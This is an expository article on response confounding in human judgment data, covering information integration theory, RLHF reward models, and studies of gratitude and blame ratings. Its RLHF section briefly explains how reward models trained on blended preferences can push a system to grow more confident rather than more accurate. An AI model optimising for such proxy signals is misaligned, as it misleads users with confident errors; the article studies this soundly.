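# Response confounding in human judgment data: when people answer a different question from the one they were asked

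## What it means to answer a different question

Researchers often measure things by asking people to judge them. A psychologist may ask how grateful someone feels, and an artificial intelligence (AI) company may ask which of two chatbot answers is better. Each usually treats the reply as a measurement of whatever the question was about, but sometimes the reply reflects something else as well. Suppose a researcher asks a person to rate only the accuracy of two chatbot answers to a medical question. Both answers contain the same mistake, but one hedges and the other sounds confident, and the person rates the confident one higher. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowdworkers similarly overlooked more factual errors in assertive text.

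In this example, accuracy is the *target quantity*, which is what the researcher asked people to judge and takes the response to measure. The *components* of a judgment are the separate considerations that go into it, such as intent and harm in a judgment of blame. *Response confounding* occurs when a response partly or wholly reflects a quantity other than the target. The person in the example may well have understood the instruction and tried to follow it, but the mark reflects tone as well as accuracy.

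"Response confounding" is a descriptive label, not an established theory. Psychologists, survey researchers and computer scientists have each studied parts of the problem, mostly without referring to one another's work and using different terms. The word "confounding" comes from statistics, where two influences are confounded if their effects cannot be separated using the data.

### From stimulus to rating

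People go through several mental steps to turn what they are judging into the number they write down. Norman Anderson, a founding member of the psychology department at the University of California, San Diego, developed a theory of these steps called information integration theory. The department's profile page, *Norman Anderson*, lists publications ranging from studies of first impressions in 1965 to *Moral Science* (2012), a book on deserving, blame and legal judgment.

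Anderson divides the path into valuation, integration and action. In valuation, the person turns each stimulus, or piece of information (S₁, S₂, …), into a subjective value (ψ₁, ψ₂, …) that bears on the judgment at hand. A reader of the medical answer puts some value on the dosage it recommends, and perhaps also on its tone. Integration combines these values into one internal judgment (ρ), which nobody else can observe. Action turns that judgment into an observable response (R), such as a mark on a scale or a click on one of two buttons.

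An unwanted quantity can enter at any of the steps. A reader who knows no medicine may take the confident tone as a sign that the dosage is right, so the tone changes how they value the dosage (valuation). Another reader doubts the dosage but still gives the answer some credit for its pleasant prose (integration). A third concludes that the answer is wrong but likes it anyway, and has only one scale on which to report both (action). All three might write down the same number, but the first needs medical knowledge, while the third mainly needs a second scale.

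A researcher who takes the number at face value makes what Anderson calls the *identity assumption*, that a person's report faithfully measures the experience behind it. On this assumption, someone who reports gratitude of 7 felt gratitude of 7. The assumption can fail in two ways. The report may distort the internal judgment, ρ, for instance because people avoid the ends of a scale. Or the report may be accurate, but ρ itself may mix gratitude with something else, such as tone. Using the scale honestly and carefully fixes only the first problem, because an accurate report of ρ will still include any tone that went into it.

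### A simple model of a mixed rating

A linear model is enough to show what such a blend does to data:

R = w_T·T + Σ w_i·C_i + error

R is the rating, and T is the value of the target quantity. Each C_i is the value of another component, and the sum runs over all of them. Each weight w is how many points the rating changes when the quantity it multiplies rises by one point and everything else stays the same. The error term is accidental variation, which averages to zero. A researcher who makes the identity assumption takes w_T to be 1 and every other weight to be 0.

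Suppose an answer scores 4 out of 10 for accuracy and 8 out of 10 for how confident it sounds. If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 in the rating and confidence a weight of 0.3, the expected rating is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 2.8 + 2.4 = 5.2, which is 1.2 points too high as a measure of accuracy.

Adding raters does not correct this error. Suppose individual ratings scatter around 5.2 with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of the average falls from 0.4 with 25 raters to 0.02 with 10,000, but the average stays close to 5.2, which is 1.2 points from the true accuracy. The expected squared distance between the average rating and the true accuracy is 1.2² + 2²/n, or 1.44 + 4/n, where n is the number of raters. The first term is already larger with three raters, and recruiting more does not reduce it. Agreement among raters does not show that their ratings are accurate either, because people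 who all give tone the same weight will agree with one another.

The two weights add up to 1, which makes the model an *averaging rule*, meaning that the judgment is a weighted average of the values of its components. Under such a rule with a single extra component, the bias equals w_C × (C − T), in this case 0.3 × 4, so it varies from item to item. Answers that are confident but wrong, or hesitant but right, get biased ratings, while an answer whose confidence matches its accuracy gets the correct one. A researcher who tests a questionnaire only on answers of the latter kind will therefore miss the bias.

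Response confounding can also reverse a ranking. If answer A has an accuracy of 6 and a confidence of 3, and answer B has an accuracy of 5 and a confidence of 8, the expected ratings are 5.1 for A and 5.9 for B. The less accurate answer gets the higher rating, even though accuracy has more than twice the weight of confidence.

The numbers are invented, and real judgments need not be linear. People may multiply considerations instead of adding them, or consider tone only when they are unsure about the content. A single rating also doesn't reveal the weights, because an unbiased rater would give the same 5.2 to an answer with an accuracy of 5.2. To learn about w_C, an experimenter has to change C and hold T fixed. If the answer's confidence drops from 8 to 3 while its mistake stays the same, the rating should fall from 5.2 to 3.7 under the model, but it should stay the same if the rater judges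 accuracy alone.

The confident answer may sometimes deserve its higher score. Where confident speakers are right more often than hesitant ones, tone is evidence of accuracy, and a rater who cannot check the facts may do better by using it. This is reasonable for the rater, but it leaves the researcher with a score that can change when accuracy does not. How much this distorts the results depends on whether confident answers in the material being rated are still more likely to be correct. There is little reason to count on that with text from language models, since anyone can instruct a model to sound authoritative.

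### Other ways for a rating to go wrong

Random error is the most familiar alternative explanation for a bad rating. A person might give the same answer a 5 on Monday and a 6 on Tuesday, for reasons unrelated to the answer. Averaging many ratings cancels these errors but doesn't remove the bias of 1.2 points.

Inattention is another separate problem. An inattentive rater might click 7 on every item without reading it, to finish sooner. Researchers can detect this with trick items. Hosking and his co-authors included responses that a model had written for a different prompt, and their annotators (people who rate or compare AI outputs to produce data) rated these below the genuine response more than 97% of the time. Most annotators were evidently reading the responses, so carelessness is a poor explanation for their leniency towards assertive text.

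In the typical case of response confounding, the rater is sincere. A liar knows the answer to the question and reports something else, like a rater who sees the mistake in a medical answer but marks it as accurate because a friend works for the company that built the chatbot. Some cases fall between the two. A rater who marks down a correct answer because its tone irritated them is neither quite lying nor quite doing the task.

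Disagreement about values can look very much like response confounding in rating data. Two people who rate how offensive a joke about religion is may both be judging offensiveness, but differ because only one of them thinks religion is a fair target. If they rate how "helpful" a reply is, one may take the word to mean informative and the other emotionally supportive, so they are answering different questions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this second example in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, and they insist on the distinction because the two problems have different remedies. A developer might reasonably build systems that adapt to people's different values, but should fix the question if people have read it differently. Repeating the question will not reveal which has happened, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" gives stable answers that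 reflect a real preference about something other than what the developer had in mind. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish both cases from that of people who have no settled opinion and answer anyway.

Finally, the problem may be in the materials. If every accurate answer in a study is also long, nobody can tell whether higher ratings are due to accuracy or length. Such stimuli are confounded, and they cause this problem even when raters do exactly what the researcher asked. The researcher can fix them by adding some short accurate answers and some long inaccurate ones. Raters may still give credit for length, but the researcher will be able to detect it.

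### How preference labels become a reward

A blended rating can lead psychologists to a mistaken conclusion about people, and in AI development it also affects how a product behaves, because developers train systems on human judgments. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains an AI system to score well on a reward learned from those judgments. Developers could ask annotators to score each output, but they more often ask for a ranking or a choice. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on machine-written text, suggests this may be because rankings are easier to collect and training needs a lot of them.

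An annotator reads a prompt and two outputs and picks the better output. The record of that choice is a *preference label*. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a *reward model*, a second model that takes an output and returns a single number. They then adjust the original system so that its outputs get high numbers from the reward model, which now stands in for human judgment.

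To get from choices to numbers, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, each item has a hidden strength p, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as an exponential, p = e^u, turns this into

P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

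The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have the same score u, the annotator is equally likely to pick either. If A's score is higher by 1, the annotator has a 73% chance of picking A, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is a logistic regression on score differences. Because only the differences matter, adding 100 to every score would leave every probability unchanged.

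The formula does not specify what u is. It would fit equally well if annotators chose by accuracy, by length or by a mixture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, says that the reward "represents whatever aspects of the response the annotator or feedback system is using". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model approximates human preferences and not the true reward, which nobody observes. The designers separately assume that u is the quantity they wanted. This is the identity assumption again, applied to choices instead of ratings.

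The earlier pair of answers shows what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose developers ask annotators to pick the more accurate answer, but u is the same blend as before, 5.1 for the accurate and hesitant answer A and 5.9 for the less accurate and confident B. Annotators then choose A with probability σ(−0.8), about 31%. If they had judged accuracy alone, with scores of 6 and 5, they would have chosen A about 73% of the time. A reward model that fits the labels well will learn to score B above A. The usual check, testing the model on held-out labels, won't reveal the problem because the same people produced those labels in the same way. Training against this reward also rewards confidence directly. Three extra points of confidence add 0.9 to the reward and one extra point of accuracy adds 0.7, so if the extra confidence is easier for the system to produce, it will tend to become more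 confident rather than more accurate.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes annotators' preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common sources of error in preference data, along with their preference for long answers that only look more helpful. It recommends fact-checking and expert labels to reduce errors from fluent wrong answers.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), then at the AI company OpenAI, made an early argument that this part of AI development needed social scientists. They considered a plan to teach an AI system human values by asking people many questions about what is better or worse. They expected different ways of asking to interact differently with human biases and so to yield better or worse answers. They also noticed that "better or worse" mixes fact with value, since a system that learns which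 statements are better would learn to approve of "rain falls from clouds" as well as statements that depend on what people value. They warned that such a system might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" asks social scientists to study, among other things, "What questions are people better at answering?" If people answer one formulation badly, developers could switch to another. The paper argues that many of the uncertainties in AI alignment concern human psychology and call for experiments on people, which can start before machines improve. It proposes, for instance, debates in which two human experts, one honest and one lying, try to convince a human judge who knows less than either.

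"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" is a call for research and reports little evidence of its own. It describes an informal trial in which a layperson judged a debate on a question in theoretical computer science. The judge picked the liar as the honest debater after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In the next trial, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout.

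## Why ratings of gratitude mix several judgments

Psychologists studying gratitude encountered a version of this problem in the 1970s. In *Integration of Intention and Outcome in Moral Judgment* (1976), Lane and Anderson (the psychologist who developed information integration theory) described a benefactor doing something for a recipient and asked participants to judge the recipient's gratitude. They varied how far the benefactor meant to help (intent) and how much good the recipient got out of it (benefit). They paired the levels of intent with the levels of benefit, so some cases combined kind intentions with a small benefit and others combined a large benefit with little intention to help.

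Participants judged these cases in two forms, as stories and as bare statements of intent and benefit. A story is closer to how people learn about favours in life, but its details can prompt other judgments, for instance if the recipient seems needy or the benefactor pushy. Bare statements leave out most of these details, but they make it obvious that the experimenter is varying intent and benefit.

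Ratings of gratitude rose with both the benefactor's intent to help and the level of benefit. When Lane and Anderson plotted the ratings against intent, with a separate curve for each level of benefit, the curves were roughly parallel, so they concluded that people were averaging the two. Oddly, gratitude stayed above zero even when the intent to help was zero. Anderson later suggested that participants had conflated gratitude to the benefactor with appreciation of the benefit, which they had not been asked to rate.

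### "Should feel" and "would feel"

Published descriptions differ on what the participants judged. According to the abstract of the 1976 paper, they judged how grateful the recipient *should* feel, which is a judgment about a norm. According to Anderson's later book, they judged how grateful the average person *would* feel, which is a prediction.

Suppose a man lends his neighbour a ladder only because he wants the neighbour's vote in a dispute over parking. Someone might think the neighbour owes him nothing and answer 1 out of 10 to the "should" question. The same person might expect most people to feel some gratitude anyway and answer 5 to the "would" question. Neither answer is a mistake. Philosophers debate the "should" question separately, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a section on when a person owes gratitude.

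People also hold one another to such norms. In the last of three experiments in *Gratitude Is Morally Sensitive* (Zhou, Nussberger and Yu, 2024), 276 observers read about people who were offered help by immoral means. The observers found recipients who felt grateful less likable and less moral than those who felt uneasy. Such an observer could easily predict that a recipient would feel grateful and still disapprove of the gratitude.

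Lane and Anderson's result is odder if the question used "should" than if it used "would." If the question was how the average person would feel, a rating of 3 for an unintended benefit may be a good forecast, since many people feel something like gratitude for good luck. If the question was how the recipient should feel, the same 3 means that the recipient owes something to a person who never tried to help. Anderson's explanation is needed much more in the second case.

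### From parallel curves to an averaging rule

Under an adding rule, the rating is R = w_I·I + w_B·B, where I is the value of the intent, B is the value of the benefit and the two w's are weights. Replacing a small benefit B₁ with a larger one B₂ raises the rating by w_B × (B₂ − B₁). Intent does not appear in that expression, so the distance between the two curves is the same at every level of intent, and the curves are parallel. An averaging rule divides the same sum by the total weight:

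R = (w_I·I + w_B·B) / (w_I + w_B)

As long as the weights stay fixed from case to case, this only shrinks all the distances by the same factor, so the curves stay parallel. Under a multiplying rule, R = I × B, the distance between the curves is I × (B₂ − B₁), which is zero at zero intent and grows as intent rises, so the curves fan out.

Inferring a rule from the curves also assumes that people use the rating scale evenly. If someone multiplies but compresses high judgments near the top of the scale, the curves could look parallel instead of fanning out. The cases with zero intent guard against this. Anything multiplied by zero is zero, so a person who multiplies makes the same judgment there whether the benefit is large or small, and uneven use of the scale can't turn equal judgments into different ratings. If the curves are still separate at zero intent, people are not simply multiplying.

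Adding and averaging both produce parallel curves, so the experimenter also needs judgments made from intent alone to tell them apart. Suppose a person who knows only the benefactor's intent gives a judgment of 8, then learns that the benefit was worth 6. Under averaging with equal weights, the judgment falls to (8 + 6)/2 = 7. If the judgment from intent alone was 4, the same benefit raises it to (4 + 6)/2 = 5. Under adding, a benefit with a positive value would have raised both judgments. The opposite-effects test checks whether the same piece of information lowers a high judgment and raises a low one.

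Averaging and adding also predict different slopes. With intent alone, the two judgments are 4 points apart (8 and 4), but with the benefit included they are only 2 points apart (7 and 5). Under averaging, the weights are shares of a fixed total, so any weight given to the benefit reduces the weight of intent. The curve for intent alone is therefore steeper than the others and crosses some of them, whereas under an adding rule it would be parallel to them.

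People may, however, guess a fact they haven't been told. Someone who hears only that a benefactor meant very well might assume that the help was also very useful. Suppose this person follows the adding rule R = 0.5·I + 0.5·B and, when the benefit is unknown, assumes that it equals the intent. An intent of 8 alone then yields 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8, and learning that the benefit was only 6 lowers the judgment to 7. For an intent of 4, learning that the benefit was 6 raises the judgment from 4 to 5. These are the same numbers as before, but here they come from a person who adds and guesses. So the test rules out adding only if people do not guess the missing benefit in this way, which an experimenter could check by asking what benefit they imagined.

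Anderson proposed an averaging rule for blame as well, with harm in the place of benefit.

### Gratitude when nobody meant to help

On a common philosophical view, a benefit given without goodwill does not call for gratitude. *Gratitude's Fitting Growth* (Telech, 2026) describes gratitude as a response to a benefit that someone gave benevolently. If a natural event or a malicious person happens to bring about something I want, I may be glad, but I don't ordinarily feel inclined to thank anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes gratitude to a benefactor for something they did from mere appreciation, which may be called for when gratitude is not.

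If gratitude requires both goodwill and a benefit, it is natural to model it as their product, which is zero when either is zero. Anderson's suggestion would then be that participants reported a blend of this product and their appreciation of the benefit. This blend explains why ratings stay above zero without any intent to help. But it also predicts that the benefit affects ratings more when goodwill is greater, and the parallel curves count against that.

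The table illustrates this with invented values on a scale from 0 to 10. Gratitude proper is I × B / 10 and appreciation is B. Each cell shows the rating for a benefit of 4, then the rating for a benefit of 8.

| Intent | Gratitude as a product | Half product, half appreciation | Average of intent and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | 3 and 6 | 4.5 and 6.5 |
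| 10 | 4 and 8 | 4 and 8 | 7 and 9 |

The blend and the average give identical ratings at zero intent, so the odd result alone can't be used to distinguish them. As intent increases from zero, the gap between the ratings for the two benefits grows from 2 to 3 to 4 under the blend but stays at 2 under averaging.

Changing the proportions of the blend does not make the curves parallel. If the rating is nine parts appreciation to one part product, raising intent from 0 to 10 adds 0.4 points for the smaller benefit and 0.8 for the larger one. With equal parts, it adds 2 and 4. In any mixture that includes the product, intent matters twice as much for a benefit of 8 as for a benefit of 4. If the rating is pure appreciation, intent does not matter at all. The fan could be hard to see in real data if all the benefits in a study had similar values, since the effects of intent for benefits of 7 and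 8 would differ by a ratio of only 7 to 8. But where the benefits are far apart and intent has a clear effect, parallel curves are strong evidence against this version of Anderson's explanation.

Another version is still possible, in which what people feel towards a benefactor may depend on goodwill alone, whether or not the help succeeds. Morgan, Gulliford and Kristjánsson point out in *A New Approach to Measuring Moral Virtues* that most people know what it is to be "grateful for the thought" when a benefit never materialises. If ratings mix this feeling in equal parts with appreciation of the benefit, the result is 0.5·I + 0.5·B, which is exactly the averaging rule.

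Lane and Anderson's participants may also not have conflated anything. If ordinary people use "gratitude" for a feeling that depends on the average of goodwill and benefit, the participants answered the question correctly, and only someone with the narrower philosophical concept would see a mixture. The curves look the same whether or not participants conflated the judgments. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to have people rate appreciation separately.

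### What happened when the helper wanted something

More recent experiments, with far more participants than most early studies, also show that gratitude persists. Jo-Ann Tsang reported in 2006 that people feel more grateful for kindly meant favours than for selfish ones, while their sense of indebtedness hardly changes. In *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, Chan, Lim and colleagues (2025) repeated two of Tsang's studies with 759 students in the United States, compared with 92 and 86 participants in the originals.

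In one of the two tasks, students imagined a friend offering them money for textbooks. Each student read one of three versions and gave ratings from 1 to 7. In one version, the friend was really concerned about them. In another, the friend was doing the favour "in order to borrow your car next weekend". In the third, the motive was not stated, but the friend asked for the car a week later.

| Average rating | Kind motive | Unclear motive | Selfish motive |
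|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 6.59 | 6.14 | 5.48 |
| Indebtedness | 5.09 | 5.09 | 5.09 |
| Size of the favour | 6.27 | 6.16 | 5.67 |
| Selfishness of the friend | 1.71 | 3.02 | 4.81 |

Even the friend who wanted the car received a gratitude rating of 5.48. This is not quite a case of zero intent, because students rated that friend 4.81 on a scale whose top meant "motivated mostly by selfish reasons", and many evidently saw some concern too. Still, the gratitude scale encourages the conflation that Anderson described, because it averages ratings for "grateful", "thankful" and "appreciative". A student who appreciated having the money but felt little towards the friend could honestly give "appreciative" a high rating.

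Chan and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 for the three ratings. Alpha measures how consistently a set of items ranks people, and its maximum is 1. This is good evidence that the ratings are consistent, but alpha would be just as high if people used all three words to report relief at being able to pay for the books.

In the row for the size of the favour, students rated the favour about half a standard deviation smaller when the friend had a selfish motive, although the help was money for textbooks in every version. The motive may have changed how much they valued the money, in which case the judgments were mixed at the valuation step. Or the students may have correctly answered a loosely worded question, since "how much of a favour" covers motive as well as money, and a person who lends money to get a car is arguably doing less of a favour.

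Zhou and colleagues found a starker example when they asked 172 people in the United States and China to imagine an ordinary offer of help from someone who was either unfaithful to a romantic partner or good at learning languages. When the helper was unfaithful, participants rated their expected benefit 8.9 points lower out of 100 and the helper's intention to help 15.5 points lower. There is no obvious reason why infidelity should make the help less useful. Such spillovers are a problem for the curves in Lane and Anderson's design, because the argument from parallelism assumes that a given benefit keeps the same value when the intent behind it changes.

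In the other task, Chan and colleagues had students recall a real favour that was either unselfish or selfish. Gratitude averaged 6.54 for unselfish favours and 4.05 for selfish ones. Indebtedness differed much less, at 3.91 and 3.49. But students who recalled unselfish favours also recalled bigger ones (4.71 against 3.53 for size), so intent was confounded with benefit. After the researchers corrected statistically for size, intent still had a large effect on gratitude but no detectable effect on indebtedness. The size of the favour predicted the two feelings about equally well, with standardised coefficients of 0.37 for gratitude and 0.38 for indebtedness.

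That correction is imperfect, since the textbook scenario shows that people's ratings of size already partly reflect the motive. The scenario itself did not need the correction, and indebtedness was the same for all three motives. However, the selfish version also made students think that the friend expected more in return (5.89 against 3.65), and students who saw higher expectations reported slightly more indebtedness. The stronger expectation of repayment may have raised indebtedness while the less impressive favour lowered it. An earlier experiment by Welsh and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite as a conflicting result, found less indebtedness after self-interested favours.

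### Which feelings belong on the scale

Tesser, Gatewood and Driver's *Some Determinants of Gratitude* (1968) strongly influenced how psychologists think about gratitude. They traced it to three judgments by the recipient: that the benefactor meant to help, that the benefactor gave something up to help, and that the help was valuable. However, they measured gratitude by averaging ratings of gratitude and indebtedness.

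In the textbook scenario, gratitude was 1.11 points lower when the motive was selfish than when it was kind, while indebtedness did not change. Averaging the two scores gives 5.84 for the kind motive and about 5.29 for the selfish one, a fall of roughly 0.55. A researcher with only the combined score would see half the effect of intent on gratitude and could not tell that indebtedness had stayed the same. The size of a favour would lose much less of its apparent importance, because it predicts both feelings.

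There is still a case for including indebtedness. Morgan and colleagues found that people in Britain associate gratitude with obligation, indebtedness, guilt and embarrassment, among other things. The researchers see gratitude as a mixed emotion and doubt that laypeople separate it from indebtedness as neatly as some psychologists do. In their view, a scale of only pleasant words leaves out part of what people mean by gratitude.

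Morgan and colleagues observe that another questionnaire asks people whether the beauty of nature has often overwhelmed them, although its designers define gratitude as thankful appreciation for favours received. Natural beauty is not a favour, so on the philosophers' definition a high mark on this item indicates appreciation, not gratitude. A study by Wood and colleagues challenges the philosophers' distinction, finding that people's general tendencies towards gratitude and appreciation form a single personality trait. But even if people who tend to feel one also tend to feel the other, someone can feel only one of them in a particular case, such as that of the friend who wants the car.

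Morgan and colleagues developed an alternative, the Multi-Component Gratitude Measure, which gives a person separate scores for grateful emotions, attitudes towards gratitude, grateful behaviour, and their conception of what gratitude requires. They started with 119 statements about the first three components and used the answers of 477 people to reduce them to 29. The answers of a second sample of 1,599 people, chosen to resemble the British population, fitted the proposed structure well. Christians in that sample reported more grateful emotion than atheists, but the two groups did not differ detectably in attitudes or behaviour, which a questionnaire about feelings alone would not have shown.

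For the fourth score, people read versions of a scenario in which a colleague or acquaintance nominates them for an award. Each version changes one condition. For example, the nominator has an ulterior motive, or the award has no value to the recipient. After each version, people mark whether they would be grateful and how much, from 0 to 100. Morgan and colleagues treat a high total as a sign of a permissive concept, one that allows gratitude in many circumstances. That inference is shaky, because a person who marks 20 throughout may have a strict idea of when gratitude is appropriate, or may have a broad idea but seldom feel much gratitude. People were asked how grateful they would be, so using their answers to score their concept of gratitude needs its own identity assumption.

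### One average, two kinds of people

In the award stories, ulterior and malicious motives typically reduced gratitude without eliminating it, which fits the results for the textbook money. But when the benefit had no value to the recipient, people's answers ranged from 0 to 100. Morgan and colleagues think it reasonable that the value of a benefit matters most to some people and the intention to others.

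This creates a problem for anyone who infers a rule from group averages. Suppose half the participants in a study rate only the benefactor's intent (I) and the other half rate only the benefit (B). If the intent is 8 and the benefit is 6, half of them answer 8 and half answer 6, so the mean is 7. In general, the group mean is 0.5·I + 0.5·B. Plotted against intent, with one line for each level of benefit, the means form parallel lines that match an averaging rule with equal weights, even though no participant averaged the two.

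The group can even pass the opposite-effects test. When participants know only that the intent was 8, those who normally rate the benefit lack the information they need. If they rate the intent instead, everyone answers 8, and the mean drops to 7 once the benefit is known. If the intent was 4, learning the benefit raises the mean from 4 to 5.

Researchers can detect the difference by having each participant judge the whole grid of cases and graphing each person's ratings separately. A person who rates only intent produces rising curves that lie on top of one another, and a person who rates only the benefit produces flat lines at different heights. A person who combines the two produces rising curves that stay apart. Each participant has to judge the cases enough times to keep random error from obscuring these patterns. Repetition also helps identify people who attend to intent on one occasion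 and to the benefit on the next, since their average ratings would again imitate the rule. For an intent of 9 and a benefit of 1, someone who averages the two will keep answering about 5, while someone who switches will sometimes answer 9 and sometimes 1.

If people attend to different components, they should disagree most where the components conflict, and the spread of their answers hints that they do. In the recalled favours that Chan and colleagues collected, the standard deviation of gratitude was 0.85 for unselfish helpers and 1.92 for selfish ones. In the textbook scenario, where everyone considered the same favour, it was 0.79 and 1.24. These differences arise partly because gratitude for unselfish helpers averaged over 6.5 on a scale that stops at 7, which leaves little room for disagreement. Each student also judged only one version of the scenario, so we can't draw the individual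 curves that would show how each of them arrived at an answer.

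## What people judge when asked about blame

Anderson's averaging rule for blame has the same form as the one for gratitude, but its two components are the wrongdoer's responsibility (R) and the badness of the consequences (C). Responsibility depends largely on intent. A boy who aims a stone at a window is more responsible than a boy who trips and breaks it with his elbow. With equal weights, an accident with no responsibility (R = 0) and fairly bad consequences (C = 6) gets a blame rating of 3.

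Manuel Leon published several of the experiments behind this rule in the early 1980s. Leon combined three levels of intent with four levels of harm and asked participants how naughty the wrongdoer was. The ratings formed nearly parallel curves, as they should if people add or average intent and harm. But a minority of participants used only the intent, others used only the consequences, and a few had a special rule for accidents.

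The group's curves stay parallel when some people use a single component, but not when some apply a special rule to accidents. Suppose a fifth of the participants excuse every accident, however harmful, and otherwise average like everyone else. If people who average rate the most and least harmful acts 3 points apart, the group's curves will be 3 points apart for deliberate acts and 2.4 for accidents. That 0.6-point difference is easy to mistake for noise, so near-parallel curves don't rule out a sizeable minority who judge differently.

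When a story did not state the consequences, participants filled them in, which can make averaging look like adding. Suppose someone gives intent and harm equal weight and assumes a middling harm of 5 whenever a story mentions none. For intents of 4 and 8, this person answers 4.5 and 6.5. If the person had judged from intent alone, the answers would have been 4 and 8. Instead they are 2 points apart, the same as when the story states the harm, so the curves are parallel, as they would be for a person who adds.

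### Naughtiness, punishment and discipline

Leon's participants judged naughtiness, but other studies cited for the same rule asked about punishment or discipline. Hommers and Anderson told children and adults about a child who ruined a schoolmate's stamps and asked how much punishment the child deserved. They varied the number of ruined stamps, how culpable the child was and how much the child did to make up for the damage. Armstrong asked how much discipline a child deserved.

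If these are different quantities, the studies can still show that people average in many kinds of judgment. But they can't be pooled to find out how much intent matters to "blame", because the weights may differ between questions. Suppose judgments of naughtiness give responsibility (R) a weight of 0.8 and consequences (C) a weight of 0.2, while judgments of punishment give each 0.5. Both questions would produce parallel curves, even though the weights differ. A careless accident with R = 1 and C = 8 would score 2.4 for naughtiness and 4.5 for punishment, while a spiteful act that did little damage, with R = 7 and C = 1, would score 5.8 and 4. People would judge the spiteful child much naughtier but give the careless one slightly more punishment.

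Young children seem to treat the two questions differently. In *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgment, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) report that children start to excuse accidents at four or five when judging whether someone was "naughty", but their judgments of punishment depend on outcomes until about seven. Their sources include Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), who studied children between four and eight.

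Wording can matter even more than the child's age. In *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording* (2016), Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew told 138 children and 31 adults stories from two earlier studies. In one story, Kevin wants to scare his friend Rob with a tarantula but gives him a puppy by mistake. The original question was "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" Yes is a sensible answer, since there is nothing wrong with giving someone a puppy. When the researchers instead asked whether Kevin was good, bad or just okay, the share of answers that followed the outcome fell from 96.3% to 25.7%. Even the adults mostly judged by outcome when asked the original question, which suggests that it was a poor test of whether children understand intentions.

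The new version also left out a statement that the child in the story was nasty or nice, because it would have given the answer away. Leaving it out should have made intentions less noticeable, so this change is unlikely to explain the result.

Nobes and colleagues also asked whether the child should get into trouble. When someone's answer followed the outcome, the researchers asked whether the parents should tell the child off if they found out what the child had been trying to do. The youngest children changed 72% of these answers, and the adults changed 93%. Some people may have first been predicting what parents would do if they knew only the outcome. But the follow-up also drew attention to the child's intention, so it may have changed people's minds instead of revealing what they had meant.

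### Two answers about one act

Wilfried Hommers asked each participant how much compensation a wrongdoer should pay and how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved. When the victim was partly at fault, participants awarded much less compensation but hardly changed the punishment.

This is hard to explain if both responses measure the same quantity, blame. If the victim's fault reduced blame, both responses should have fallen, unless the punishment scale was too coarse to show the change. Courts also make this distinction, and may reduce the damages owed to a careless victim without finding the offender any less guilty. A researcher who had asked only about compensation might have concluded that people blame wrongdoers less when victims are careless.

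Giving people two scales may encourage them to keep the judgments separate. Someone who can take the victim's carelessness into account when setting compensation has less reason to let it affect the punishment. To test this, an experimenter would need another group that judged only punishment.

### Four questions about the same stories

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, compared questions by putting each one to a different group of people, using the same stories. In one story, Jenny and a partner are welding metal in a sculpture class. Jenny either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and either believes that the heat will burn it or doesn't. Then the heat burns the hand, or the partner happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote all eight combinations of these three facts for each of eight settings, making 64 stories. Each question went to 160 participants, who each read one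 story from each setting and rated it from 1 to 7.

The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings within a setting came from each fact.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should the person be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

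In a balanced design like this one, the percentage of variation a fact explains rises with the square of the difference it makes to the rating, so we need square roots to compare the differences. Belief made about √(62/3) ≈ 4.5 times as much difference as the consequence to judgments of wrongness, but only √(50/22) ≈ 1.5 times as much to judgments of blame. A researcher who used the two questions interchangeably would therefore get very different answers about how much the consequence mattered.

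The word "blame" is ambiguous, since we can blame the rain for a cancelled picnic without any moral criticism. Some participants might therefore have reported only who caused the burn. Cushman argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because judgments about punishment depended almost as much on consequences, and the word "punishment" has no purely causal meaning.

The results also help explain a long disagreement between two groups of psychologists, who may both have been right about the questions they asked. Followers of Jean Piaget, who studied moral development in children, usually asked whether someone was naughty or had acted wrongly, and concluded that adults care mainly about intentions. Attribution theorists, who study how people explain behaviour, asked about blame and punishment, and concluded that people first look for someone who caused harm.

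Cushman found that beliefs and desires mattered about as much whether or not the hand was burned, which agrees with Leon's near-parallel curves. This result also goes against attribution theorists, who held that intent should matter only when harm occurs, because without harm there is nothing to blame anyone for.

### What the punishment was for

The pattern changed when something other than the agent's act harmed the victim. In a further experiment, Cushman described a runner, Brown, who tries to kill his rival, Smith, by putting poppy seeds on his salad. Brown wrongly believes that Smith is allergic to them. In one version, Smith is unharmed. In the other, he dies because he is allergic to hazelnuts, which were already in the salad. Brown did the same thing in both versions, but 34.5% of participants gave him no prison time when Smith died, compared with 19.5% when Smith was unharmed. In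 a second sample, the figures were 45% and 16%.

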